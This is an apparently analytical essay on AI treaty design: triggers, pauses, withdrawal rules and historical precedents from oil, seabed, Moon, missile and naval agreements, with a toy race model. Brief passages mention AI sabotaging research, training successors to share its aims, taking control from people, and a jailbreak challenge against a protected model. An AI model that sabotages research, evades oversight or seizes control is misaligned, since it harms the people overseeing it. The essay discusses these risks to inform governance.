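The bar on recent models limits the tools researchers can use, rather than the amount of research they can do. Under a nine-month limit, A's researchers have to go back to a model about as good as the one B finished last month, and B's have to go back to one about as good as the model A had 17 months ago. A therefore keeps its eight-month lead, unless it lets B rent its older models. A fixed ceiling on the capability of models used for research, set at the level A reached nine months ago, would let B keep using nearly everything it has.

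The AI Futures Project likes the nine-month rule because it slows progress most when progress is fastest. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly speed up AI research would therefore expect to lose little by accepting it. The rule also delays when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own aims. But if A finished its milestone-crossing model in March, A's researchers could use that model from December. Auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

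In a full pause, companies could use their chips only to serve customers. They could still stockpile data for later training, and their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run. A pause across several countries is harder to check than a domestic one. The AI Futures Project thinks that without preparation, each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time. Equipment that lets a data centre run models but not train them could prevent that shutdown. Under a joint activation clause, governments would need to install it early because they would not know the activation date in advance.

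The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly if there were enough time to prepare. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking control from people, and the government would set a maximum of, for example, 1% a month. Even under that limit, if three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach 40% after 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹). The cap might barely affect B at first, because its weaker models are probably less dangerous. But each government would have to trust the assessors' judgement, which is much harder than trusting a measurement of how a company uses its chips.

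### Limits from the first day

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty, led by the US and China, whose limits would apply from the start rather than after a state crosses a milestone. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Permitted training above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site.

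The draft also restricts research, because the computing power needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the limit would achieve as much as a run 243 times as large does today.

Scher and colleagues see no reliable way to predict when a model will become dangerous, and they expect chips and secret facilities to spread while governments wait. Their argument that a ban on training can come too late is a particular problem for a joint activation clause. Once a laboratory has trained an AI that can do much of AI research, the ban cannot contain it, because the laboratory can set finished copies to work on better algorithms. Governments then have to control how laboratories use models as well as how they train them, which takes more invasive inspection.

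If they are right, halting large training runs, as in the example of A and B, would not be enough. The treaty would also have to forbid A from using its new model for AI research. Even a full pause would need that rule, extended to A's customers, who could otherwise do the research themselves.

The MIRI draft avoids the problem, but Scher and colleagues concede that it would mean giving up the American lead in AI and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it. States may find it easier to sign a treaty whose duties begin only after activation, but A's model will already exist by then.

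### When the limits end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found none with a specific condition for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its aim. Their exit terms mainly cover a state that wants to leave early. Finke therefore compared several conditions for relaxing, in steps, a limit on training computation. In order of importance, a good condition should track the real danger, leave states some freedom to change their minds, be easy to verify and have worked before.

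| Condition for lifting | Does it track the danger? | Is it easy to verify? | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Poorly | Yes | Companies prepare to race from the expiry date |
| No serious AI incidents | Partly | Yes | Somebody who wants the limits to stay causes incidents |
| A joint global AI project | Partly | Yes | A state keeps the limits in force by refusing to join |
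| Progress in safety | Well | Partly | Experts and governments disagree about what counts |

Of the conditions for ending the limits, progress in safety comes closest to what the parties care about, but somebody has to judge it. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limits. But governments might weigh that risk against problems such as mass unemployment differently from the experts, and may not want to leave such a large decision to them. Asking the council a narrower question would give it less power, but the answer would then depend on the test used. In one study that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge was open to anyone, several people succeeded within five days.

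Under Finke's own proposal, the limits last five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing them. The parties have to agree to these conditions, and if they can't, they may extend the limits by two years or end the agreement. With a joint activation clause, the five years would presumably start at activation, but the organisation could begin work as soon as the treaty took effect.

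The rule for what happens when the parties disagree matters a great deal. If an extension needs everyone's consent, A can reject every proposal and wait for the limits to expire. If the limits stay until everyone agrees to lift them, any party can keep the others stopped indefinitely, which is what the OpenAI employee viemccoy feared. Finke suggests the consent of a named group of parties could be enough. That helps in a treaty with many members, but much less if the group has to include both the US and China.

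Scher and colleagues would keep the limits much longer, potentially for decades. Their possible conditions for lifting them include a safety field that has been solving relevant problems for years, expert agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They would also want a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

### Who restarts first, and with how much computing power

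If every laboratory resumes on the same day, A again starts about eight months ahead. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario that the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation and not a prediction, describes a different kind of restart. The US and China pause together and then allow slower progress, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same time and rate. Any laboratory that reaches the ceiling has to wait, which gives B a chance to catch up. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that one of the plan's principles is to let other companies and countries reach the frontier.

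Laboratories would also have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, although customers' conversations would stay private. Other countries could then spot a dangerous method early and press for a ban, and a laboratory would find it harder to restart in secret.

The computing power that builds up during the limits is a problem when they end. Factories may go on making chips, and a company that could use only 5% for research could increase that amount up to twentyfold overnight. Plan A deliberately adds far more data centres, because extra computing power can help to make AI safer. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates what would follow if the deal then broke down. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. With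 k times as much, the speed therefore rises by a factor of

5^(log₁₀ k)

By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power as in 2030. That would make an explosion 25 times faster, so one that would have lasted a year in 2030 could take two weeks. By 2040 the world would have about 10,000 times as much computing power, and the same explosion would be about 600 times faster and could take less than a day. On the same assumptions, if a five-year term like Finke's began in 2030, the explosion would be about 125 times faster by the end of the term and would take three days.

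Plan A would let the US and China destroy each other's new computing power. The US would put its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival can reach them. The chips would also work only while the rival keeps sending an encrypted signal. If the deal breaks down, both countries should lose what they have built since it began, and any new race would start with roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

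Davidson, writing for Forethought, doubts that a country would carry out the threat to destroy a violator's data centres. If the US broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or do nothing and keep its own. The Americans might already have copied their best models elsewhere, in which case destroying the data centres would not put China level. China would also have to attack chip factories and robot-run industry to stop the US from rebuilding quickly, and by then these might make up most of both economies. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from attacking first in nuclear deterrence would here stop China from punishing the breach.

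One possible fix is to have highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without asking anyone. Davidson leans towards starting with a different plan, which freezes construction of chip factories and data centres but allows slow progress in software. He grants that progress through software is probably less safe, but a government can add data centres later much more easily than it can persuade people to destroy them. Negotiators could make a halt on new AI data centres one of the duties that a joint activation clause triggers.

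Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling a disagreement before somebody destroys something. In one part of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that learns on the job, and American regulators want a ban. The US president and Xi bargain, threaten and yell until Xi gives way. The critic adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a panel of experts who often disagree would have to decide whether an intelligence explosion had begun. A member of the Plan A team replied that they had deliberately imposed little structure, and that the plan would still improve on the present race. A joint activation clause needs at least an appointed body to confirm a crossing, and the parties could let the same body settle disputes about lifting the restrictions.

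### Leaving on the day of activation

A government may want to leave the treaty once it sees what activation requires. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for leaving. China is a party to it, and the US has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under Article 54, a state can leave in the way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. A could therefore withdraw on the day of activation only if B agreed or the treaty allowed withdrawal without notice. If the treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, Article 56 presumes that no state may leave, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, a state has to give at least twelve months' notice.

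On paper, then, a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal is the hardest to leave. Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. If one did, Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period by imagining an outside state that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members who gave notice when construction began could resume by the time the outside state was ready. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements, so most require longer.

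This reasoning doesn't fit a member that has just crossed the milestone, because its data centres already exist. Under the invented timetable, activation could come as late as 155 days after A crosses (91 until the next quarterly test, then 64). If A gave four months' notice as soon as it crossed, it could leave the treaty after about 120 days, before the duties ever bound it.

A twelve-month notice period, as in the MIRI draft, would close that gap, because the other members could use the year to remove the departing state's capacity to build superintelligence. MIRI adds that the departing state would have to help neutralise its own chip clusters, and would still face sanctions or even attack if it later raced for superintelligence. However, a state that has decided to leave may not cooperate in neutralising its clusters.

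Drafters could also suspend withdrawal while the duties are active. Similarly, under the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state in an armed conflict can't complete its withdrawal until the conflict ends. To stop A from leaving early, the suspension would have to cover any withdrawal notice given after the crossing, even if nobody else knew about the crossing yet.

### Changed circumstances and broken promises

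A might instead argue that circumstances have changed too much for the treaty to still bind it. Article 62 allows this only if the change is fundamental and the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the duties that remain. A crossing seems to fail the requirement that the change be unforeseen, because the parties wrote it into the treaty and agreed on what would follow. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 1997 ruling on Hungary's attempt to abandon a joint dam project on the Danube. The court held that advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty contained articles designed to accommodate change.

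The argument is sound, but it covers only the crossing, not everything that might come with it. A could claim that it foresaw an AI that does research but not a sudden three-year lead. Finke's most likely example is a state outside the treaty that gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members. Such a plea would still have to meet the other conditions, and a duty to pause remains the same duty even if pausing becomes more burdensome. Drafters can further weaken these pleas by listing the developments they expect. Article 62 also stops a state from relying on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty, for example through secret research.

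Standard withdrawal clauses leave a much bigger gap. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons (START) both let a party leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. The events don't have to be unforeseen, and the departing state judges for itself whether they have occurred. An AI that can do AI research would easily qualify. If negotiators copied the clause, Article 54 would let A leave because of its own crossing, whatever Article 62 required. To prevent this, they would have to add that neither a crossing nor activation counts as an extraordinary event.

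Article 60 covers material breaches, which include violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If A and B were the only parties and A kept training after activation, B could suspend or terminate the treaty. In a treaty with many parties, the others could do so by unanimous agreement. Any one of them could also suspend its own duties if the breach radically changed every party's position, as a race to superintelligence surely would. One state's breach could therefore release every party from the treaty's duties.

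B would gain little from its release if A was already far ahead. B would also need good evidence, because a state that stops complying over a false accusation is in breach. Great powers have trouble settling such accusations. In 2023, when Russia suspended its participation in New START, a later nuclear treaty, it alleged that the United States was not complying.

None of these rules can physically keep a great power in a treaty. Finke assumes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Many members still do not recognise its withdrawal, but it built nuclear weapons anyway.

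### States outside the treaty

A treaty can't impose duties on a state that hasn't joined. If an outsider crosses the milestone first, a clause triggered only by the parties' crossings doesn't activate. If an outsider's crossing also triggers the clause, the parties have to stop while the outsider carries on. Drafters would do better to make an outsider's crossing trigger joint measures against that state.

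Under MIRI's proposal, states that join would get access to the members' computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer ones would get technical help. Members would deny advanced chips and chip-making machines to states that stay out, and could also ban imports of their AI services and impose wider sanctions. Members would also forbid their citizens to assist banned research abroad, since even a few experienced researchers could help an outside project a great deal.

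The pressure could work because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of those, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. But Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have interests and leverage of their own. They would bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology. A treaty between the US and China alone would not guarantee that these other governments cooperate.

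The MIRI draft allows cyber or military attacks, as a last resort, on facilities where people are trying to build superintelligence. Members agree in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a non-member has not agreed to this and may well respond with force.

If members restrict chip exports only after activation, non-members can stockpile chips in the years before it. Those chips wear out and become obsolete only gradually, so the export controls would have to start when the treaty takes effect, long before any member has to slow its own research.

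## Earlier treaties in which one party's situation changed the duties of all

Negotiators have written somewhat similar clauses before, in agreements on oil, seabed minerals, the Moon, missile defence and battleships. Under each, something that one state suffered, did or invented could change what the others were required or allowed to do. Only the 1974 oil agreement has the full sequence of steps that A and B would need: a finding, a challenge, activation and lifting.

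### Sharing oil after a 7% loss

When Arab producers cut oil supplies in 1973, the industrial countries could respond together through the OECD, their economic organisation, only if every member agreed. In November 1974, sixteen of these countries therefore set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) and a system for sharing oil in an emergency. The amended treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), has one trigger for a shortage in a single country and another for a shortage across the group.

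Suppose a member normally uses 1 million barrels of oil a day and loses 120,000. It has to absorb the first 70,000, which is 7% of its normal use, and the other members must supply the remaining 50,000 in proportion to their own consumption. Each can choose to find its share by using less oil or by drawing on its reserves.

If the group as a whole loses at least 7%, every member must cut its consumption by 7%, even one that has lost nothing. At 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. Members cover the rest from their reserves, so if the group lost 10%, they would cut consumption by 7% and draw the other 3% from reserves. This group trigger is the closest of the older clauses to joint activation, because all members have to cut back on the same day, however much they hold in reserve.

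The agency's civil servants, the Secretariat, start the process by making a finding, which they must do when a large enough loss has occurred or can reasonably be expected. Governments then have about a week to review the finding before the measures take effect. According to the IEA's official history, the whole procedure takes at most 24 days, compared with 64 in the invented timetable for A and B. The founders gave the Secretariat this job, according to the same history, because they wanted a technical decision without political bargaining during a crisis.

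The measures go ahead unless a very large majority of governments votes to stop them. The 2018 text gives each of 29 countries three general votes, with extra votes for large consumers. To block help for a single country, opponents need 78 of the 87 general votes, which means 26 countries, so the country in need and three others can keep the measures in place. Blocking the group trigger takes 22 countries, which must also hold 60% of all votes. Once the Secretariat finds that the loss has fallen below the threshold, the measures end unless a similar majority votes to keep them, so no single member can hold the others to their duties indefinitely.

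The agreement has no formal penalties, but the system calculates each member's share of oil as though the member had already cut its consumption and used its reserves, so a country that does neither gains no extra oil. Before giving final consent to the treaty, members also needed domestic laws that let them carry out these duties.

Sweden asked the IEA to activate its oil-sharing scheme in May 1979, when it was more than 7% short of oil after the revolution in Iran had interrupted Iranian exports. This was the only formal request in the IEA's history up to about 1994. The agency's Governing Board found too little support and asked the Secretariat to investigate further. The Secretariat attributed the shortage to a harsh winter, reduced Soviet deliveries, price controls and technical problems. Several oil companies offered to help, and the shortage eased. A second member also fell more than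 7% short between 1978 and 1980, and Hansard (1982) records a British minister telling Parliament that both had managed without the scheme.

The voting rule that makes activation hard to block didn't help Sweden, because it applies only after the Secretariat has made a finding. Without one, a country in need has to win a majority vote for activation, so governments can leave the process unstarted much more easily than they can stop it after a finding.

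A year later the agency's director, Ulf Lantzke, told members that shortages caused by embargoes, wars and major natural disasters counted, but those caused by strikes or ordinary market fluctuations, and those that would soon end, did not. The trigger had seemed to depend only on the size of a shortage, but now it also depended on the cause. The same could happen to an AI clause if its experts agreed that a laboratory had passed the threshold but decided that the cause was a new training method and not automation.

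The 7% threshold also missed much of the harm. Oil prices doubled during 1979 and reached about $40 a barrel late the next year, yet the group's loss of supply never came close to 7%. The Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA's Weakening System* explains why this might happen again. A buyer who loses one supplier bids for oil from another, so a large disruption raises prices everywhere without leaving any one country 7% short. Auditors at GAO, which examines US government programmes for Congress, found in 1981 that errors in the data raised serious questions about whether the system would work. They also noted that the United States would have to send oil to other members in most emergencies and would benefit mostly if it faced another embargo like that of 1973. The United States had joined anyway, which is mildly encouraging for a clause that would usually burden one side more than the other.

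In the crises since then, members have mostly relied on joint releases of oil from their reserves, negotiating each one separately. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, they agreed to make 400 million barrels available, with each country submitting its own plan (IEA, 2026). In October, with 100 million barrels still to come, they decided to speed up the release and put diesel first (Abnett and Hansen, 2026, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*).

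The comparison with AI fails because the incentives to report differ. Sweden wanted to publicize its shortage because it hoped to receive oil, but a state that crosses the AI milestone has reason to conceal it. The IEA's members were also protecting themselves against outside suppliers, whereas A and B would be protecting themselves against each other. The auditors found errors even in the counts of barrels, which are much easier to measure than research ability.

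### One state's request and a two-year clock

Under the 1994 agreement on deep-sea mining, a single state can set a deadline for everybody. The agreement amended the mining rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which the International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A state whose company intends to apply to mine can ask the Authority to finish its mining regulations, and the Authority's Council of 36 states then has two years to do so. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's mining plan, using any general principles and provisional rules that already exist.

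Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, made such a request in the summer of 2021. It was sponsoring a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that hoped to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific floor. The countdown began on 9 July 2021 without a vote, giving more than 160 members of the Authority a deadline that most of them had not chosen.

The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without any regulations. A single state could trigger the deadline, but the Council has to adopt mining regulations by consensus, so any member can delay them. Opponents of mining therefore had little reason to hurry. By mid-2025, more than 35 governments wanted a ban, a moratorium or at least a pause.

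The fallback didn't take effect either, because nobody had yet applied to mine. States still disagree about whether it would require the Council to approve an application or only to consider one. In March 2023 the Council declared that commercial mining should not go ahead without regulations, and after the deadline it set a new target of 2025 for adopting them. It missed that target too, and its July 2025 meetings ended with the text still under negotiation.

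Nauru had triggered the deadline to get international rules for its partner, The Metals Company, but by then the company had stopped waiting for them. The United States has never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 US law. The company's American subsidiary applied for one within days. In January 2026 the US government finalised a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and mining permissions together.

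The drafters had hoped that the threat of mining under thin rules would push the Council to finish. A similar deadline would favor the leader in AI. If a crossing merely started two years of negotiation over the duties, A could keep working throughout. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the tasks that AI can complete would be about 100 times as long by the end. The fallback should therefore be strict, such as a full pause that lasts until the parties agree on something lighter. The leader would then have the strongest reason to finish the negotiation.

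Nauru also chose when to trigger the deadline, whereas a laboratory may cross a milestone without planning to. Missing the deadline was less harmful for the Authority than it would be for the parties to an AI treaty, because a mining company needs ships, equipment and years of work at sea before it can do much damage.

### Duties left for later

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), usually called the Moon Agreement, has a trigger that depends on technology. Article 11(5) commits the parties to set up an international regime for mining the Moon's resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". One merit of this wording for anyone drafting an AI clause is that the duty starts before mining becomes feasible.

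The agreement assigns no one to decide when mining is about to become feasible, and it contains no deadline, fallback or draft of the regime. It lists only the regime's purposes, which include safe development of the resources and equitable sharing of the benefits. States must also report any resources they discover, but only as far as is "feasible and practicable".

To bring the question to a review conference, a third of the parties would have to request one and a majority would have to agree. The agreement had 18 parties in 2019, according to a United Nations document, so six would have had to make the request and ten to agree. Saudi Arabia has since withdrawn. The parties have never held such a conference, although the agreement has been in force since 1984.

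O'Brien (2021), in *Exclusion or Sharing?*, described access to space resources as becoming more feasible and discussed what an agreement under Article 11 of the Moon Agreement could look like. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. Congress gave American companies rights to the resources they extract in space in 2015, and the US-led Artemis Accords of 2020 endorse extraction without the regime that Article 11 envisages. Even if all the parties declared tomorrow that it was time to set up that regime, they would mostly be binding states that cannot mine the Moon. A joint activation clause for AI would have the same defect if either the US or China stayed out.

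The Moon Agreement's parties have waited four decades without much harm because nobody was close to mining the Moon. An AI research milestone might go from "about to become feasible" to achieved in a few months.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union left a similar duty to be agreed later, although both had the relevant technology and both had joined. Their Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, which then meant interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. The negotiators knew that somebody might one day use lasers instead. Agreed Statement D, published in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), provided that if anyone created systems based on "other physical principles", specific limits on them "would be subject to discussion" in a joint commission and to agreement as an amendment.

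The two sides thus had to discuss a new invention, but its owner could refuse every proposed limit. Even so, the statement seemed fairly harmless until one side wanted to build such a system. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme on missile defence, including weapons in space. In October 1985 his administration put forward a new reading of the treaty that would allow it to develop and test these weapons.

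The treaty defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The dispute was largely about whether that list was complete. On the traditional reading, the word "currently" made the list an example, so the treaty's ban on developing, testing or deploying space-based systems covered lasers too. Statement D then mattered only for new kinds of fixed, land-based defences, which the ban did not cover. On the administration's reading, the list was complete, so lasers fell outside the ban and only Statement D applied to them. Since Statement D mentions the obligation "not to deploy", the United States would be free to develop and test lasers in space.

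Within days the administration said it would keep its programme within the traditional reading as a matter of policy, while maintaining that the law allowed more. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the secret negotiating record and rejected the new reading in 1987. Congress then settled the matter by refusing to fund tests that went beyond the traditional reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. The joint commission with the Soviet Union played little part.

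In a joint statement, the US and Russian presidents agreed that neither side would develop, test or deploy certain space-based components "based on other physical principles" for defence against shorter-range missiles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). Because this limit explicitly covers all three activities, the argument of 1985 could not be applied to it. But the two governments took 25 years to agree on it, and the United States never ratified the agreements that followed.

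In 1972, the American negotiators of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty stated that failure to agree with the Soviet Union on more complete limits on offensive weapons within five years could endanger supreme US interests and justify withdrawal. The five years passed without such an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002. A state might not use an exit it has reserved for itself, even when the condition is met, if the rest of the treaty still suits it.

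An AI clause that obliged the parties only to discuss limits after one of them crossed the milestone would probably lead to a dispute like the one over the ABM Treaty in 1985, with each side's lawyers reading the definition to favour its own laboratories. The ABM dispute was about weapons that nobody managed to deploy while the treaty lasted, so a long argument carried little risk. An AI system that had crossed the milestone would already be doing research while the parties argued.

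### When one navy's refusal loosened the limits

The London Naval Treaty of 1936 worked in the opposite way to a joint activation clause, since one state's conduct loosened a limit on the others. Britain, the United States and France agreed that no new battleship would carry guns larger than 14 inches in calibre. Japan had walked out of the conference, and the three were unwilling to accept smaller guns than a likely enemy. They therefore provided that the limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the five signatories of the 1922 Washington naval treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937.

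Japan refused in March 1937, and the limit rose to the level already set in the text. Nobody had to investigate, vote or interpret anything, because whether a government has agreed to a limit by a certain date is a matter of public record.

The release helped some navies more than others. American designers had planned their new battleships so that turrets with three 16-inch guns could replace turrets with four 14-inch ones, and the navy made the change. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new ships and kept them to avoid delay. States that expect an AI clause to activate, or to lapse, can prepare as the American designers did. If the limits on AI research were about to end, a laboratory with chips, data and experiments ready would gain much more on the first day than one without them.

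The treaty also contained escalator clauses, which let a party exceed the limits if another state's shipbuilding threatened its security. Under Article 25, if a state outside the treaty built or acquired an oversized ship, each party could depart from the limits as far as it judged necessary. A party departing from the limits first had to notify and consult the others, so that together they could keep the departures small.

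By the beginning of 1938, Britain, France and the United States suspected that Japan was building battleships above the 35,000-ton limit in the 1936 London Naval Treaty, but Japan kept its shipyards closed to outsiders. On 5 February they asked Japan to assure them by 20 February that it was not building such ships. Japan declined. They took the refusal as sufficient reason to act, and in June they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. Their suspicion was correct, but they had underestimated Japan's plans. In November 1937 Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

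The three governments had no proof, a problem A and B would also face, so they asked Japan a direct question, set a short deadline and treated a refusal to answer as grounds for action. An AI treaty could do the same when a state won't let evaluators in. But Japan's silence only permitted the other navies to build more, whereas under a joint activation clause one state's silence would oblige all the others to stop. A follower that wanted to halt the leader could do so just by refusing to answer. Drafters might therefore let a refusal trigger closer inspection of the silent state, or provisional duties, before it binds everyone fully.

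A clause that loosens limits is also much easier to carry out, because governments need no persuading to do what they already want to do. Britain, the US and France would probably have built larger ships even without Article 25. Under the clause they kept talking and had a new common limit, at least until the war, but it did nothing to restrain Japan. The company escape clauses that Karnofsky suggests work the same way and have the same weakness, with the least cautious developer ending up determining how fast the others move.

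### Choosing a trigger for AI

Five treaties picked for their resemblance to the clause can't show how often such triggers succeed. They do show where each one stuck.

| Clause | What sets it off | Whose agreement it needs | Duties written in advance? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil sharing, 1974 | A loss of 7% | Nobody's, once the Secretariat has made a finding | Yes, in detail | No activation in the first twenty years, despite two shortfalls above 7% |
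| Deep-sea mining, 1994 | One state's request | Every Council member's, to adopt the rules | No | The Council missed the deadline |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Mining is about to become feasible | The parties' | Only the aims | No regime |
| Agreed Statement D, 1972 | A new kind of missile defence | Both parties' | No | A long dispute about its meaning |
| Gun calibre, 1936 | A refusal by a set date | Nobody's | Yes | The limit rose on time |
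| Escalator clause, 1936 | An oversized ship outside the treaty | Nobody's, after notice and consultation | No, each party decided how far to go | The limit rose to 45,000 tons |

Governments that didn't want to act usually took advantage of whichever step was not automatic. For oil, that step was the finding, and for seabed mining it was the adoption of the rules. For A and B, it is likely to be the declaration. They could make the declaration more automatic by having the joint body publish a test score every three months and treating any score above the threshold as a finding, which would stand unless somebody overturned it. This would also produce more false alarms.

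The oil agreement guards against mistakes by letting a very large majority vote to block activation, but this safeguard doesn't transfer well to a treaty between two rivals. Most of the 29 countries have no great stake in whether Sweden gets extra oil, so 26 votes against activation would be good evidence of an error. With only two parties, either each can block the finding alone or neither can, which is one more reason to put outsiders on the joint body.

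These cases are strong evidence for writing the duties in advance. Parties that left them for later had to negotiate when at least one of them already knew what it stood to lose. The duties should also be specific to each state. In March 1979 the IEA's members agreed to cut their collective demand by about 5%, but the agreement wasn't binding and didn't set how much each would cut. According to the IEA's own history, this substantially weakened the effort, and in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 the agency gave each country its own figures.

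But duties written in advance can go out of date, as the oil formula did when the market changed. The oil agreement lets members add emergency measures at any time if they all agree, and settle many practical details by majority. An AI treaty would need something similar, perhaps with a rule that the old duties continue while the parties argue about new ones.

Choosing between a technological trigger and a measured one is harder. "About to become feasible" and "other physical principles" were so vague that parties could ignore the first and fight over the second. A date or a percentage is much clearer, but an oil crisis did severe economic damage without reaching the 7% threshold, and no one could check compliance with the 35,000-ton limit without access to Japanese shipyards. "AI that can carry out a research project" is a technological trigger. Replacing it with a number, such as a time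 horizon, would make it clearer, but an AI crisis could then occur without reaching that number.

The IEA's members dealt with that risk by adding lighter measures for losses below 7%, in 1981 and again in 1984. This supports a two-stage trigger for AI, but governments could use the first stage to avoid the second. IEA members took measures in 1980 partly to keep any of them from reaching the point where the heavier sharing system would be justified. This did no harm with oil, because the lighter measures also eased the shortage. With AI, governments might agree to more tests and reports to avoid declaring a crossing, while the laboratory's research continued at the same speed.

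## Why a shared trigger removes the fear of being bound first

How much A or B would lose by stopping depends on whether the other stops too. A small model of their race shows the size of this difference, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of how fast anyone's AI is improving.

### One year with and without a treaty

The model measures progress in months of work at today's pace. State A reaches the milestone, at position 0, on the first day, when State B is seven months behind, at −7. Finke assumes a similar gap between the United States and China. Once a state crosses the milestone, AI does much of its research, so each calendar month adds three months of progress. The activated duties require a full stop and end for both states at month 12.

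Without a treaty, A works at triple pace all year and reaches 36 (12 × 3). B takes seven months to reach the milestone and spends the other five at triple pace, which brings it to 15 (5 × 3). A's lead over B grows from 7 to 21 (36 − 15).

Under an individual trigger, A stops at 0 on the first day. B continues for seven months until it also reaches 0 and has to stop. Both are still at 0 at month 12, so the gap between them is zero.

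Under a joint activation clause, A stops at 0 and B stops at −7 on the same day. Neither moves for the rest of the year, so the gap stays at 7.

| Design | A at month 12 | B at month 12 | A's gap over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Individual trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint activation clause | 0 | −7 | 7 |

If one state leads another by L months, and each state works k times as fast after crossing the milestone, the gap between them grows to k × L months without a treaty, stays at L with a joint clause and falls to zero with an individual trigger. The last result requires the follower to reach the milestone before the duties end, which a follower 24 months behind could not do.

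### What each state gives up

A loses its whole lead under the individual trigger, while the joint clause moves the burden to B. On position alone, B still does better under the joint clause than with no treaty, because it ends the year 7 months of work behind A instead of 21.

B's benefit depends entirely on how much crossing the milestone would speed up A's research. If it made no difference, k would be 1, and B would end the year seven months behind with or without the clause. B would then gain nothing from pausing except whatever reduction in danger the pause brought. The leading companies disagreed in late 2026 about how much AI was speeding up their own research, so B's government could not be sure how much it would gain.

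The benefit may also be short-lived. If both states restart at month 12, A immediately works at triple pace, while B needs another seven months to cross the milestone. By month 19, A is 21 months of work ahead, as it would have been without a treaty. B keeps its gain only if the terms for lifting the restrictions hold A back for a while, as a shared ceiling on capabilities would.

The model also assumes that B works equally fast whether or not A is moving, which is probably wrong. The economist Li Gan (2026) drops this assumption in *Agreements Have a Clock* and lets the follower learn from the leader as well as do its own research. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress from the leader's discoveries. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. Gan takes the 12 months from a judgement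 by the AI Futures Project and derives the 81% from it, so neither figure is a measurement. If they are roughly right, A would lose its lead more slowly under an individual trigger than in the simple model, and it would keep some of that lead after a pause of under a year.

### Separate pauses of equal length

Drafters could try to fix the individual trigger by giving each state its own twelve-month pause. A would stop from month 0 to month 12, and B from month 7 to month 19. When B restarts, A has worked for seven months at triple pace and is 21 months of work ahead. B would need seven months at triple pace to do the same work, so A has its seven-month lead back. The result is the same for any length of pause, as long as it is equal for both states.

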